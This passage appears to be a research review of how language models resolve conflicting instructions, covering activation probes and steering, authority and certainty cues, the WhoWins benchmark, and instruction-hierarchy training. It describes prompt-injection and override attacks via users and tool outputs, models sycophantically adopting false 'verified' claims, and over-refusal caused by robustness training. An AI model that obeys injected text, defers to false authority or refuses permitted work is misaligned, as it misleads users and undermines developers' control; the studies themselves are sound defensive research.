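Some of this success is possible without the model's activations, because certain rules nearly always win. A classifier given only the pair of rules, which way round they were and the two wordings reached 80%. The plain difference did only slightly better. The researchers treat the adjusted difference's 17-point lead as evidence that the activations contain information beyond these surface features.

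That lead may be overstated. The surface classifier adds up a separate weight for each feature, so it can't represent a preference for plain English over JSON that holds whoever asks for it. Under such a preference, the system rule wins when it requires plain English and loses when it requires JSON, so the outcome depends on the combination of the pair and its direction. A baseline that predicts the usual winner for each pair in each direction would be harder to beat.

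Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad (2026), in *One Skill Takes Over*, used that standard in a related experiment. They gave models two skill files with different rules for the same job, such as writing a commit message. Most replies followed one file's rules and dropped the other's. For those replies on three small models, guessing whichever file the model usually followed for that pair and order was right 96% to 99% of the time. They could not show that a probe predicted the choice better than always guessing the first file when they tested it on pairs left out of its training. They had only 16 pairs, so they could have missed a modest advantage.

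Balp-Straffon and colleagues' probes were also highly accurate on Qwen2.5-7B (95%) and gpt-oss-20b (93%), but they used tokens that the models had already generated. Qwen's best result came from the last token of the reply. By then the model had followed one rule or the other, so the probe was detecting the outcome rather than predicting it.

In both models, probes trained on one category of rule transferred poorly to others. Average accuracy on a new category was 50% for Qwen and 56% for gpt-oss, compared with 68% and 65% within a category. The activations may therefore contain separate signals for different kinds of rule, and no general signal for whether the model will follow the system or the user.

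### Changing the winner

A signal that predicts the reply may play no part in producing it. To test this, the researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B by adding a vector to its activations at layer 12:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is a direction and α sets the strength. The researchers used four conflicts: JSON versus plain English, bulleted versus numbered lists, past versus present tense, and "Hello" versus "Greetings". They ran each conflict in both directions, which gave 768 replies per setting.

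Strong steering can ruin the text. In one setting, 98.3% of the replies were repetition loops, yet the programs counted 27.6% of them as following the system's rule. The researchers therefore excluded broken replies when calculating system compliance.

| Direction added | Strength | System compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13.2% |
| Probe for one conflict (range of four) | 5 | 11% to 26% |
| Average of the four probes | 5 | 39.5% |
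| Average of the four probes | 6 | 45.6% |
| Average of the four probes | 7 | 53.0% |

The average of the four logistic-regression directions worked much better than any of them alone. This may be because each direction mixes features specific to its own rules with features common to all four conflicts, and averaging dilutes the specific features while keeping the common ones.

The adjusted difference separated the outcomes best on these four conflicts, but steering with it raised compliance only to 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition. An invented example shows how this can happen. One feature differs by 2 units between the outcomes, with a typical spread of 2, and another differs by 0.5, with a spread of 0.1. The second predicts the outcome correctly about 99% of the time and the first about 69%, so an accurate probe relies on the second. But if later layers mostly use the first, changing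 the second has little effect on compliance.

Other studies disagree about whether good separation predicts good steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that separation along the difference-of-means line predicted steering across 36 datasets. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reported a similar correlation in several model families. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no relationship across 50 behaviors, but it measured the distance between the groups' averages, and groups with distant averages can still overlap if each is widely spread.

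These studies compared different behaviors, while Balp-Straffon and colleagues compared different directions for the same behavior. Both findings can be right if separation along the difference-of-means line indicates which behaviors are easy to steer but the direction with the best separation for a given behavior isn't the best one to add. The results would be easier to compare if Balp-Straffon and colleagues had also reported steering with the plain difference of means.

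Steering also worked unevenly. At the best setting, compliance was above 65% in six of the eight combinations of conflict and direction, but it stayed very low when the system's rule was to use JSON or past tense. When the system instead asked for plain English or present tense, compliance was 85% and 95%, respectively. In these two conflicts, the vector may have pushed the model toward plain English and present tense, whether the system or the user had asked for them. The list and greeting conflicts are better evidence that steering favored the system, because compliance rose whichever of the two opposing instructions the system gave.

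The figure for present tense may also be too high, because the program mostly looks for past-tense verbs and treats a reply without them as present tense. At a strength of 5, one reply about saving money switched to the future tense ("You will not be able to go on vacation"), and the program counted it as following the system's rule.

An earlier attempt to make the same model favor the system prompt had failed. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, started from the finding in *Control Illusion* that claims of social rank sway models more than the system role does. Zeng built a vector from prompts that presented one rule as the majority view, hoping to give the system prompt the same influence. In a test with conflicting word limits, the vector shortened replies whether the request for brevity came from the system prompt or the user. A random vector also shortened replies in one of the two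 arrangements.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues didn't compare their vector with a random one, but Razmara and colleagues made that comparison for clashing skills. A vector calculated from 15 jobs changed which skill won on the remaining job in 38% to 49% of cases, compared with 0% to 3% for random vectors of the same size. This makes a real effect on Llama-3.1-8B more plausible. But unlike Razmara and colleagues, Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested their vector on the same four conflicts they used to build it, so how well it would work on the other 37 conflicts is unknown.

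The steering experiment used only one model, and the locked-authority wording had almost no effect on it. The experiment therefore can't show whether emphatic wording works by shifting the same activations. Steering gpt-oss-20b would be more informative, because the locked wording raised its compliance by 27 points. The wording and the steering would probably share a mechanism if the locked wording shifted that model's activations along a direction that also raised compliance when added artificially, and if canceling the shift removed the gain.

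## Claims of rank, expertise and certainty

A prompt can name the person behind a request ("The CEO requires this"), mention that person's expertise, or express certainty ("I am certain"). These claims don't change what the prompt asks for or asserts, but they may change how much weight a model gives to the request or assertion. Some of them also carry information, as the locked-authority system wording does. A textbook is more likely to be right than a rumor, so a model has reason to treat them differently. A stranger's claim to be certain gives the model much less information.

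### One sentence of emphasis on a system rule

*Control Illusion* (AAAI 2026) tested both emphasis and rank. It combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible rules, such as English against French, or at least 300 words against fewer than 50. One rule went in the system prompt and the other in the user message with the task. Each combination was run twice, with the rules swapped the second time, for a total of 1,200 conflicts. In a second version, the system prompt introduced its rule with "You must always follow this constraint." The table shows how often the models followed only the system prompt's rule, both in these short prompts and in longer, more detailed versions.

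| Model | Short, plain | Short, emphasized | Long, plain | Long, emphasized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.1% | 11.8% | 8.9% | 8.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8% | 10.8% | 10.8% | 18.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14.2% | 31.7% | 17.8% | 25.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.3% | 32.6% | 41.0% | 47.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.7% | 49.4% | 41.8% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o | 47.0% | 63.8% | 35.8% | 40.7% |

On average, the extra sentence raised compliance by 9.8 percentage points in the short prompts and 4.7 in the long ones. With 1,200 replies behind each figure, chance could explain Qwen's gain in the short prompts but not the other gains. Still, emphasis didn't make the system prompt reliable. Only one figure in the table is above 50%, although all six models followed a single rule at least about 75% of the time when nothing conflicted with it.

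Llama-3.1-70B gained the most, rising 17.5 points from only 14.2%. This counts against the idea that emphatic system rules help only models that already favor the system prompt. But the closely related Llama-3.3-70B barely responded to stronger wording in the test by Balp-Straffon and colleagues, so the result may depend on the exact rules and wording.

An earlier version of *Control Illusion* also tested a plain statement of priority: "Follow Constraint 1 over Constraint 2 when they conflict." With this sentence, models followed the intended constraint more often, but not consistently. The sentence worked at least as well in the user message as in the system prompt, so its content seems to have mattered more than its source.

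### CEOs, journals and majorities

To test rank, the researchers put both rules in one user message and stated who or what backed each one. In some messages, a CEO required one rule and an intern required the other. In others, one rule came from the journal *Nature* and the other from a personal blog, or a majority (such as 90% of surveyed experts) backed one rule and a minority backed the other. The table shows how often three models followed the higher-ranked rule, counting only replies that followed exactly one of the two.

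| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

The researchers conclude that these social labels influence models more than the system role does, but the figures support a weaker claim. Each rule had the higher-ranked label half of the time, so a model that ignored the labels would follow the higher-ranked one 50% of the time. Qwen followed the CEO's rule 54.0% of the time, which is close to that. If Claude's 32.4% is right, it followed the intern about twice as often as the CEO. The labels look powerful mainly by comparison with the system role, since all three models followed the user's rule more often than the system's.

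The evidence is stronger for the majority label, which moved all three models in the expected direction. GPT-4o-mini responded to every kind of label. But the experiment never put a label in conflict with the system role, so it can't show whether a user who claims to be the CEO could override a developer's rule.

Zeng extended this work to 120,000 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B and measured how much each rule's tokens contributed, through attention, to the first token of the reply. The majority's rule contributed more than the minority's in 71% of prompts, but the system's rule contributed more than the user's in only 6.5%. Probes for the CEO, journal and majority conflicts used similar directions in the model's activations, while the probe for system-user conflicts used a different one. The model may therefore process a rank stated in words separately from the rank implied by a message's role.

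### Credentials and precedence

Barkett's master's thesis, *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), tested how rank affects deference between paired models. Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano each rated how positive a movie review was, from 0 to 1. Each copy then read a description of its partner, saw both ratings and could revise its own. Barkett counted a model as deferring if it moved its rating toward its partner's by more than 0.01.

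In a pilot, the two copies' descriptions differed only in credentials and expertise, such as a PhD and 18 years of experience. Their deference rates differed by 6 points, which was not statistically significant (p = .23). For the main experiment, Barkett called one copy the "senior expert and team leader" and the other the "junior trainee", and specified whose judgment took precedence. The difference rose to 35 points. The table shows the main experiment's results, with about 500 reviews in each row.

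| Partner of GPT-4.1-nano | Rank given to GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-nano deferred | Partner deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| Another copy | Senior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Senior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Junior | 77.1% | 74.1% |

Barkett argues that models respond to instructions about authority more than to social signals. The model has to decide how to use the information that a partner has a PhD, whereas a statement that the partner's judgment takes precedence specifies how to settle a disagreement. This is plausible, but the pilot doesn't show that credentials have no effect. Its 6-point difference (p = .23) implies a standard error of about 5 points, so the true difference could be as large as 16. The main experiment also added job titles and precedence together, so either could have caused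 the larger effect.

The pairs with GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model, are harder to interpret. Barkett suggests that the models have some sense of their relative ability, which overrides the assigned ranks. But GPT-4.1-nano deferred to the weaker model nearly as often as the weaker model deferred to it. GPT-3.5-turbo deferred 74% to 78% of the time whatever its rank, so it may have ignored the labels. Two copies of one model probably also give the same rating more often than two different models do, so they have fewer chances to defer.

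In both kinds of pair, the clearest effect was that GPT-4.1-nano deferred much less when it was senior. Giving one agent in a team a senior title to settle disputes could therefore make it ignore useful corrections.

### From hedged to verified sources

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested whether a claim of authority can make a model give up a correct answer. They asked eight models trivia questions, kept the ones each model answered correctly, and asked them again with a note such as "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]", where X was wrong. The note overturned 45% to 88% of the correct answers in seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, and the exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro.

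One experiment gave five open models notes that suggested a wrong answer to a question. The question and the wrong answer stayed fixed while the description of the answer's source changed, so any difference in the results must come from that description. In every model, a hedged suggestion overturned the fewest of the model's answers and a verified source overturned the most, but the order of the two wordings in between varied.

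That wording makes the hedged note both less authoritative and less certain than the verified one. Kumar and Chopra also vary both authority and certainty when they compare the verified source with a user who claims to be a domain expert and "pretty sure" of the answer. Most models followed the verified source more often, but that could be because the user sounded less sure.

Another of their tests better separates the speaker's authority from the confidence of the claim. The prompt attributed the same quoted claim to either "a verified expert source" or the user. In three open models, attributing it to the expert moved the answer probabilities toward the wrong answer by 20 to 50 points more than attributing it to the user did. The claim sounded equally confident in both versions, so the speaker's stated authority must have made the difference.

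They then tried to make the models process a verified speaker as if it were the user. They calculated a direction in the activations that distinguishes the two kinds of speaker, and shifted the activations along it without changing the prompt. This removed 55% to 61% of the gap. Shifting them the other way made the models trust the user more.

Kumar and Chopra also checked whether the notes' emotional tone explained their effect. Using a list of words rated for pleasantness and intensity, they found directions for both qualities. Neither overlapped much with the direction for authority, and removing them did not reduce agreement with the wrong source. This is good evidence against emotional tone as the explanation, but the notes contained no capitals or threats, so the experiment didn't test those.

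### Certainty without a source

Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, tested the effect of stated certainty more directly. They gave small open models false statements about familiar things and checked whether the models repeated them or answered from memory. Qwen2.5-7B followed the false statement about 90% of the time when the wording had high authority ("The grass is definitely purple") and 14% of the time when it had low authority ("There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple").

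Researchers compared five ways of making a claim seem stronger or weaker: its wording, the credibility of its source, the evidence cited, the degree of consensus, and the speaker's confidence. For each, they calculated the difference between the model's average activations for the strong and weak versions. Adding the difference for any of the first four to the activations of Qwen and Llama made the models more likely to treat claims as true, including claims presented in the other ways. The models may therefore combine different kinds of support into a common signal of how reliable a claim is.

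By contrast, raising the stated confidence from "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" changed how often Qwen followed the false claim by only about one percentage point, and the direction calculated from that contrast had little effect on any kind of prompt. A ceiling effect can't explain this, because directions from the other contrasts could still make the model follow claims in the confidence prompts more often.

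To find out whether the unedited model relies on these directions, Shih and colleagues swapped activations between matched prompts:

h′ = h + (z_high − z_low)s

Here h is the activation for a low-authority prompt, s is the authority direction, and z is the position of each prompt's activation along s. They made this change at eight layers, then did the reverse for high-authority prompts. They report that the swaps reproduced 68% of the effect of authority in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo. But these figures add the effects of both swaps and divide by the gap between the two kinds of prompt only once, so a perfect result would be 200%. On average, each swap reproduced 34%, 28% and 15% of the gap, respectively. Swaps along random directions did almost nothing, so the effect is real but smaller than reported.

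The shared signal also has limits. On questions about materials, swaps using directions learned from questions about colors closed 9% of the gap, compared with 57% for directions learned from materials (both on the same 200% scale).

The near-zero effect of certainty comes from one model, one pair of phrases and one narrow task. However, Kumar and Chopra cite a 2026 study by Dubois and colleagues in which models agreed with users more when the users professed certainty. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) describes the same pattern, with agreement rising from question to statement to conviction. Moving from a question to a statement changes more than tone, since a question may not assert anything, but moving from a statement to a conviction is close to the change that hardly affected Qwen.

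Studies of disagreement usually combine a stance, such as "I think you are wrong", with a different answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) separated the two for short factual questions and found that naming the answer accounted for almost all of the effect. A confident user who also names an answer may therefore be persuasive mainly because of the answer.

### When expertise matters

Barkett's pilot found little effect of credentials, but a larger study found a strong one. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave 11 open models exam questions in math, law and medicine with a one-line hint that a certain person "thinks the answer is" a particular option. Only the person's title changed. On one set of medical questions, wrong hints lowered the accuracy of a small DeepSeek-R1 model by these amounts:

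| Person giving the wrong hint | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −1.9 |
| Third-year medical student | −3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | −35.6 |

The word "thinks" is neither emphatic nor certain, so the title alone must account for the difference. The pattern was less regular in some other models. Mammen and colleagues read each model's choice directly from its answer probabilities, without letting it reason first, and several models scored close to random guessing even without a hint. DeepSeek-R1 got 54.3% of these questions right without a hint, so its results are more informative.

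The findings may differ partly because the studies attributed expertise to different people. According to Kumar and Chopra, *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found little effect of stated expertise alone. In its first-person prompts, users described their own level, for example as a novice who had just started exploring statistics. Mammen and colleagues instead cited an outside expert. The task probably matters too, because a physician's title is highly relevant to a medical question, while a PhD is less relevant to judging whether a movie review is positive.

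The same pattern appears in newer models. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested two GPT-5.6 models (Terra and Luna) and two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on academic questions they had answered correctly. They added a sentence supporting a plausible wrong answer and attributed it to the user, another person, an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool. The models adopted the wrong answer far more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it was presented as the user's own belief. When a professor and the user supported different wrong answers in the same prompt, models that changed their answer usually sided with the professor.

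Shapira and colleagues also told models that a source was right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The higher the figure, the more often the models adopted the source's answer. This is some of the best evidence that information about reliability affects models independently of tone, because the wording stays equally neutral and only the number changes.

A claim of authority can influence a model even when it is false. Most of the models were nearly as likely to adopt a wrong answer when the user said a tool had returned it as when the tool actually did. Schuster (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that 13 open models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but that repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference.

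### Belief and obedience

For factual claims, the evidence suggests that models respond more to stated authority than to an intense tone. Titles and accuracy rates changed answers without any emphatic wording. The results for professed certainty are mixed. It hardly affected Qwen, but Dubois and colleagues found that it made models agree with users more. However, no study has varied authority and tone independently, for example by having a novice and a professor each make the same claim both calmly and in capitals.

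The evidence is weaker for instructions. In *Control Illusion*, "You must always follow this constraint" improved compliance in most of the models, while the CEO label barely changed Qwen's compliance and seems to have reduced Claude's. Barkett's strongest result came from telling the models whose judgment to follow, which is closer to a rule than to a credential.

Trusting a source and obeying it are also different decisions. A physician is a good authority on drug doses but has no special right to decide whether a chatbot answers in French. Kumar and Chopra point out that an agent could ignore a document's order to override its instructions and still believe the document's false account of the task. Training a model to respect the instruction hierarchy therefore doesn't necessarily stop it from believing a false claim labeled "verified".

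An instruction to resist one source can also make a model resist others. Shapira and colleagues tested system prompts meant to stop models from giving in to users. The prompts mentioned only the user, but they also made models less willing to accept answers from experts, textbooks and tools, even though half of the suggestions in this test were correct. The two effects were closely correlated (0.87 for the four newer models). A developer who adds such a rule should check whether the model still accepts good corrections.

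## Position, message role and agreement between sources: the WhoWins experiments

A model may follow the user's rule over the developer's for reasons unrelated to the sources' ranks. A system prompt comes first, has its own message role and usually reads like a policy, and any of these can affect which rule the model follows. In October 2026, Laddha and colleagues published WhoWins, a benchmark that separates these effects. It keeps the text of each instruction fixed and changes only its position, the role of the message that carries it, and the label that names its source.

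WhoWins has 1,080 scenarios, each with a task and up to five instructions that no single reply can satisfy together. The instructions are plain one-line rules about which tool to call first, where to write a file, how to format the output, in what order to run three steps, or whether to carry out a restricted action. Claude Opus 5 wrote the scenarios one at a time, and the researchers reviewed them.

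The WhoWins experiments tested 14 open models with 0.6 to 122 billion parameters, from Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5 families and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Each Qwen model ran with thinking off and on, but gpt-oss always reasons, so there were 26 configurations in total. Programs scored all 1,887,356 replies.

### Five sources and five naming styles

In one scenario, the task is to write a web service's response about customer accounts, and five sources each require a different style for the field names. The names in the last column are invented.

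| Source | How it reaches the model | Required style | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's policy | System message | camelCase | accountId |
| Repository configuration | Same system message | PascalCase | AccountId |
| User | User message | kebab-case | account-id |
| Tool result | Output of a configuration lookup | SCREAMING_SNAKE_CASE | ACCOUNT_ID |
| Saved note | User message after the task | snake_case | account_id |

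Under the instruction hierarchy, the model should use one of the two styles in the system message. Qwen3-8B with thinking off used SCREAMING_SNAKE_CASE, the tool's style. But it had first called the lookup tool again, and the benchmark answers such a call with the same line, so when the model replied, the tool's rule was in the context twice and was also the most recent. One reply can't show whether the rule's source, repetition or position determined the style, so the main experiments vary these separately.

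Most of the results count only "decided" replies, which followed exactly one source's option. "Usable" replies also include those that did nothing or gave an answer nobody requested, but exclude those that were cut off or faulty.

### Order matters most within one message

To test the effect of order, Laddha and colleagues set the user's rule against the saved note, putting both in the same message as the task or each in its own message before the task. The first rule won 72% to 95% of decided replies across configurations when everything was in one message, but only 23% to 63% when the messages were separate. For Qwen3-14B with thinking off, the first rule's share fell from 85% to 26%, so splitting the message reversed which rule usually won.

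The first of two rules also had the advantage inside the system message, where the second won only 11% to 36% of the time. OpenAI wants the later of two equally ranked rules to win, but its gpt-oss models followed the first rule in a message about three times out of four.

Across messages, the three families behaved differently. The table gives each family's range as percentages of decided replies. The third row covers conflicts among the user, the tool result and the saved note, with each pair tested in both orders.

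| Result | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rule wins, same message | 72–90 | 80–95 | 75–76 |
| First rule wins, separate messages | 25–48 | 23–63 | 53 |
| Later rule wins, separate messages | 69–89 | 60–81 | 51–58 |
| Operator's rule wins when placed first | 6–17 | 12–42 | 63–76 |

The task's position also matters. On Qwen 3, the later rule's advantage was 17 to 29 percentage points smaller when both rules came before the task. The researchers suggest that a rule after the task may read as a correction to it. A reminder could therefore have quite different effects just before and just after a request.

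Putting an important rule last doesn't reliably increase compliance either. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) tested conflicts between an agent's saved memory and a skill file, and swapped their order. In conflicts about facts and procedures, two Llama models and a gpt-oss model followed the skill more often when it was closer to the task, by 6 to 28 percentage points, though most of these shifts were individually uncertain. In conflicts about style, both Llama models followed the skill less often when it was closer, dropping from 39% to 21% and from 32% to 15%. In conflicts about permission, the larger Llama model followed the skill 97% of the time in either order.

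### The system message doesn't always help

The operator's rule, placed first, won most decided conflicts on gpt-oss and a minority on every Qwen model. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to favor the operator's rule, but gpt-oss also uses a different chat format. It often took no action, usually because it asked for missing content. When every usable reply is counted, the operator's rule won 35% of the time on gpt-oss-20b and 51% on gpt-oss-120b, compared with about 30% on Qwen3.5-122B, which is similar in size to the larger gpt-oss model.

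Coming first can't fully explain why Qwen 3 followed the operator's rule so rarely. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B followed the earlier of two rules 16% of the time when neither came from the operator, but only 7% of the time when the earlier rule was the operator's.

The researchers then sent the operator's rule, with its label, either in the real system message (the developer message on gpt-oss) or as text in an ordinary user message. The table shows how often the rule won, as a percentage of decided replies.

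| Model | System, first | User message, first | System, last | User message, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, thinking off | 9 | 25 | 51 | 68 |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking on | 22 | 27 | 64 | 63 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, thinking on | 42 | 47 | not possible | 60 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75 | 68 | 88 | 54 |

Moving the rule to the end helped Qwen3-14B in either kind of message. On gpt-oss-120b, the same move helped when the rule was in the developer message but hurt when it was in a user message. A developer who changes both a rule's position and its message role can't tell which change caused the result.

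In tasks that involved choosing a tool or writing a file, the operator's rule did worse in the real system message than in a user message in all 26 configurations, by 6 to 49 points. This is surprising because the system message is supposed to carry more authority. Nearby tool definitions could be weakening the rule. When a request offers tools, the software that assembles the prompt puts their definitions in the system or developer message, so a rule in that message sits beside a block of technical text, while a rule in a user message comes after it.

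Format tasks offered no tools, and no configuration showed the drop on them, which fits this explanation. The tasks about ordering steps and restricted actions fit it less well. They also offered tools, but the gpt-oss models followed the operator's rule 19 to 26 points more often when it was in the developer message. Adding unused tools to the format tasks would test whether the tool definitions themselves cause the drop.

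Longer surrounding text may also weaken a system rule. In 50 scenarios, Laddha and colleagues embedded each rule in realistic text, such as an operator prompt of about 200 words. The operator's share fell from 76% to 46% on gpt-oss-20b and from 85% to 70% on gpt-oss-120b. The competing rules were also embedded in longer text, so the drop isn't due to length alone. Still, a test with a one-line system prompt may overstate how reliably a model follows the same rule in a real product.

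The user's rule won between 53% and 79% of its conflicts with the tool's rule. Most configurations also followed a tool's rule less often than a user's when nothing opposed it, so part of this modest advantage did not come from ranking the user above the tool.

### Does an instruction win if more sources ask for it?

A rule given by several sources is a kind of repetition, and a model might treat the copies as votes. In the agreement experiment, three to five sources each supported one of two options. The option with more sources won 66% to 75% of decided replies.

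This looks like deference to the majority, but a model that ignored agreement would score about the same. Suppose it picks one source at random and follows it. If two of three sources agree, their option wins two-thirds of the time. With five sources, there are 30 ways to form a two-against-one split, 20 to form three against one, 10 to form three against two, and 5 to form four against one. If each appears equally often, the larger camp wins

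(30 × 2/3 + 20 × 3/4 + 10 × 3/5 + 5 × 4/5) / 65 ≈ 69%

A model that always followed the last rule would also score about 69%, because the last rule is more likely to belong to the larger group. A strict majority vote would score 100%.

Laddha and colleagues made a more careful prediction of how often each model would side with the larger camp, based on its behavior in two-way conflicts and taking account of source and position. The prediction was 68% or 69% for every configuration. Models sided with the larger camp more often than predicted in 13 of the 26 configurations and less often in two. Qwen3-4B with thinking off exceeded its prediction by the most, siding with the larger camp 75.4% of the time against a predicted 68.5%.

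Repeating an instruction in an extra source does make the model more likely to follow it, mostly because each copy is another chance for the instruction to be in the position, or come from the source, that the model happens to follow. The copies in the experiment came from different sources, so it doesn't cover a developer who states one rule twice. It also isn't much evidence about copying a whole prompt, which probably helps for a different reason.

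### Why two-way tests can mislead

Most hierarchy benchmarks test two instructions at a time, but an agent may face three or more. Laddha and colleagues give an example in which the two-way results can't predict what happens then. Suppose two models each rank sources A, B and C afresh for every reply, with these frequencies:

| Ranking, best first | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50% | 20% |
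| B, A, C | 20% | 50% |
| C, B, A | 30% | 0% |
| C, A, B | 0% | 30% |

In two-way tests, both models follow A over B half the time, and follow either of them over C 70% of the time. But when all three sources conflict, Model 1 follows A in 50% of replies and B in 20%, while Model 2 does the reverse.

For the real models, accounting for whether each rule came before or after the task improved forecasts of larger conflicts in every configuration. But even the best guess based on which sources were present and their order was correct about the winner in only 44% to 70% of replies, so the particular rules and chance also matter a lot.

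### Stating the priority as a number

A developer can also state the ranking explicitly. In another experiment, the system message specified that lower priority numbers take precedence, and each of two rules had a number from 1 to 6. Both rules were in user messages with the same label, and half the time the higher-priority rule came first, so neither position nor role could favor the right answer.

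| Model | Thinking | Followed the ranking, decided replies | Followed the ranking, usable replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Off | 51.3% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Off | 75.7% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | On | 95.4% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | On | 98.5% | 87.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Always on | 91.5% | 47.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Always on | 94.3% | 72.0% |

Thinking raised Qwen3.5-122B's score on decided replies from 75.67% to 95.44%. The researchers also used slightly different sampling settings with thinking on, but these seem unlikely to explain a 20-point gain. The larger reasoning models mostly followed a ranking given in plain numbers, with no capitals or stern language. This fits the suspicion that the "locked" system wording tested by Balp-Straffon and colleagues worked by stating a priority rather than by sounding forceful.

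Yet no model kept any two priority levels in order in 95% of usable replies. The stricter count also treats replies as failures if they took no action or the scoring programs couldn't classify them, so falling short of 95% doesn't mean the models often picked the wrong rule. For someone relying on the ranking, inaction may be a nuisance or exactly the safe outcome, so the two columns measure different things.

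Thinking helped less when the ranking was implicit. It made five of the seven Qwen 3.5 model sizes less likely to follow an operator's rule placed first in the system message. Thinking seems to help a model apply a written ranking, but not necessarily infer one from the type of message.

A smaller experiment varied the number of instructions from 2 to 12 and measured how often a model followed either side of a conflict instead of ignoring both. Going from one conflict to three among eight instructions had no clear effect in any model family. With a single conflict, going from two instructions to twelve lowered this rate by 18 points on Qwen 3.5, but not on the other families. The Qwen 3.5 result may be specific to one layout, since the rate rose again when the same twelve lines contained six conflicts.

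Developers can't count on a model to report these conflicts. In two-way tests, at most 2.9% of decided replies mentioned the conflict or hedged about it, so a rule can lose regularly without the replies showing it.

### How companies train the ranking

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of training models to rank their instructions. The paper compares a language model to an operating system that gives every program full access to the machine. Computers avoid this by assigning levels of privilege, and the researchers proposed doing the same for messages. They generated training examples in which a lower-ranked instruction was either compatible with the higher-ranked one or conflicted with it, then trained GPT-3.5 to follow the compatible instructions and ignore the conflicting ones.

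Guo and colleagues built on this with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes replies, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write replies that score well. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model writes a task with a rule in a higher-ranked message, a blank space for a lower-ranked one, and a short program that checks whether a reply follows the rule.
2. An attacker model fills the blank with a message designed to make the other model break the rule. It tests drafts, sees which ones work, and revises them.
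3. The model in training answers the final prompt several times. The program scores the answers, and training favors those that kept to the rule.

The attacks get harder as the model improves, because the attacker always tests its drafts on the latest version. Training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 robustness tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. When people could keep refining their attacks, they succeeded in 36.2% of assignments against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one.

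Such training can also teach a model to refuse too much. When the researchers left out the tasks that penalize needless refusals, average robustness was slightly higher (0.957 instead of 0.941), but the score for avoiding over-refusal fell from 0.950 to 0.831, and helpfulness on safety-sensitive requests fell from 0.773 to 0.613. Even with those tasks included, the trained model did a little worse in ordinary chat, winning 66% of comparisons with OpenAI's older o1 model, down from 71% before the training.

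Guo and colleagues also tested repeating the higher-ranked rule after the lower-ranked message, known as the sandwich defense. This made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust, with a slight loss of general ability. The trained model gained little from such additions to the system, lost more general ability than the original did, and in some cases became less robust. Advice to repeat an important rule may therefore become outdated as training improves.

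Other researchers have changed the training data or the scoring. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Bolliger and Jäger, 2026) extends the ranking to five levels and penalizes a violation more when the two levels are further apart. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) pairs two text-processing instructions and runs a program for each to produce the right and wrong replies, so no human or model has to judge the training examples.

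### Closed models

WhoWins covers only open models. For closed models, the best recent evidence is the July 2026 benchmark by McCauley and colleagues, which tested 32 configurations. In one set of conflicts, a user challenged a system rule, and in the other, a tool returned text meant to change the user's task. The table gives the percentage of conflicts in which the model followed the higher-ranked instruction.

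| Model | System against user | User against tool output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3 | 97.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 |
| Grok 4.20, reasoning | 92.7 | 61.2 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4 | 5.4 |
| Average of 32 | 84.6 | 69.6 |

These tests didn't vary the order of the messages, so they can't separate the effect of a message's rank from that of its position, as WhoWins does. However, the system rule always came before the user's request, so a model that favored the latest message would have failed most of the conflicts. GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 clearly didn't behave like the Qwen 3 models in WhoWins. Both now have successors, so the Qwen results are a poor guide to current closed models.

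McCauley and colleagues also tested three levels of firmness in the system rule. Across the 99 scenarios that used all three, average compliance was 78.3% when the prompt stated the rule directly. It rose to 93.2% when the prompt also closed loopholes, such as encoding a forbidden word, and told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule. Compliance rose from 91.9% to 98.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 33.1% to 70.6% for Qwen 3 235B.

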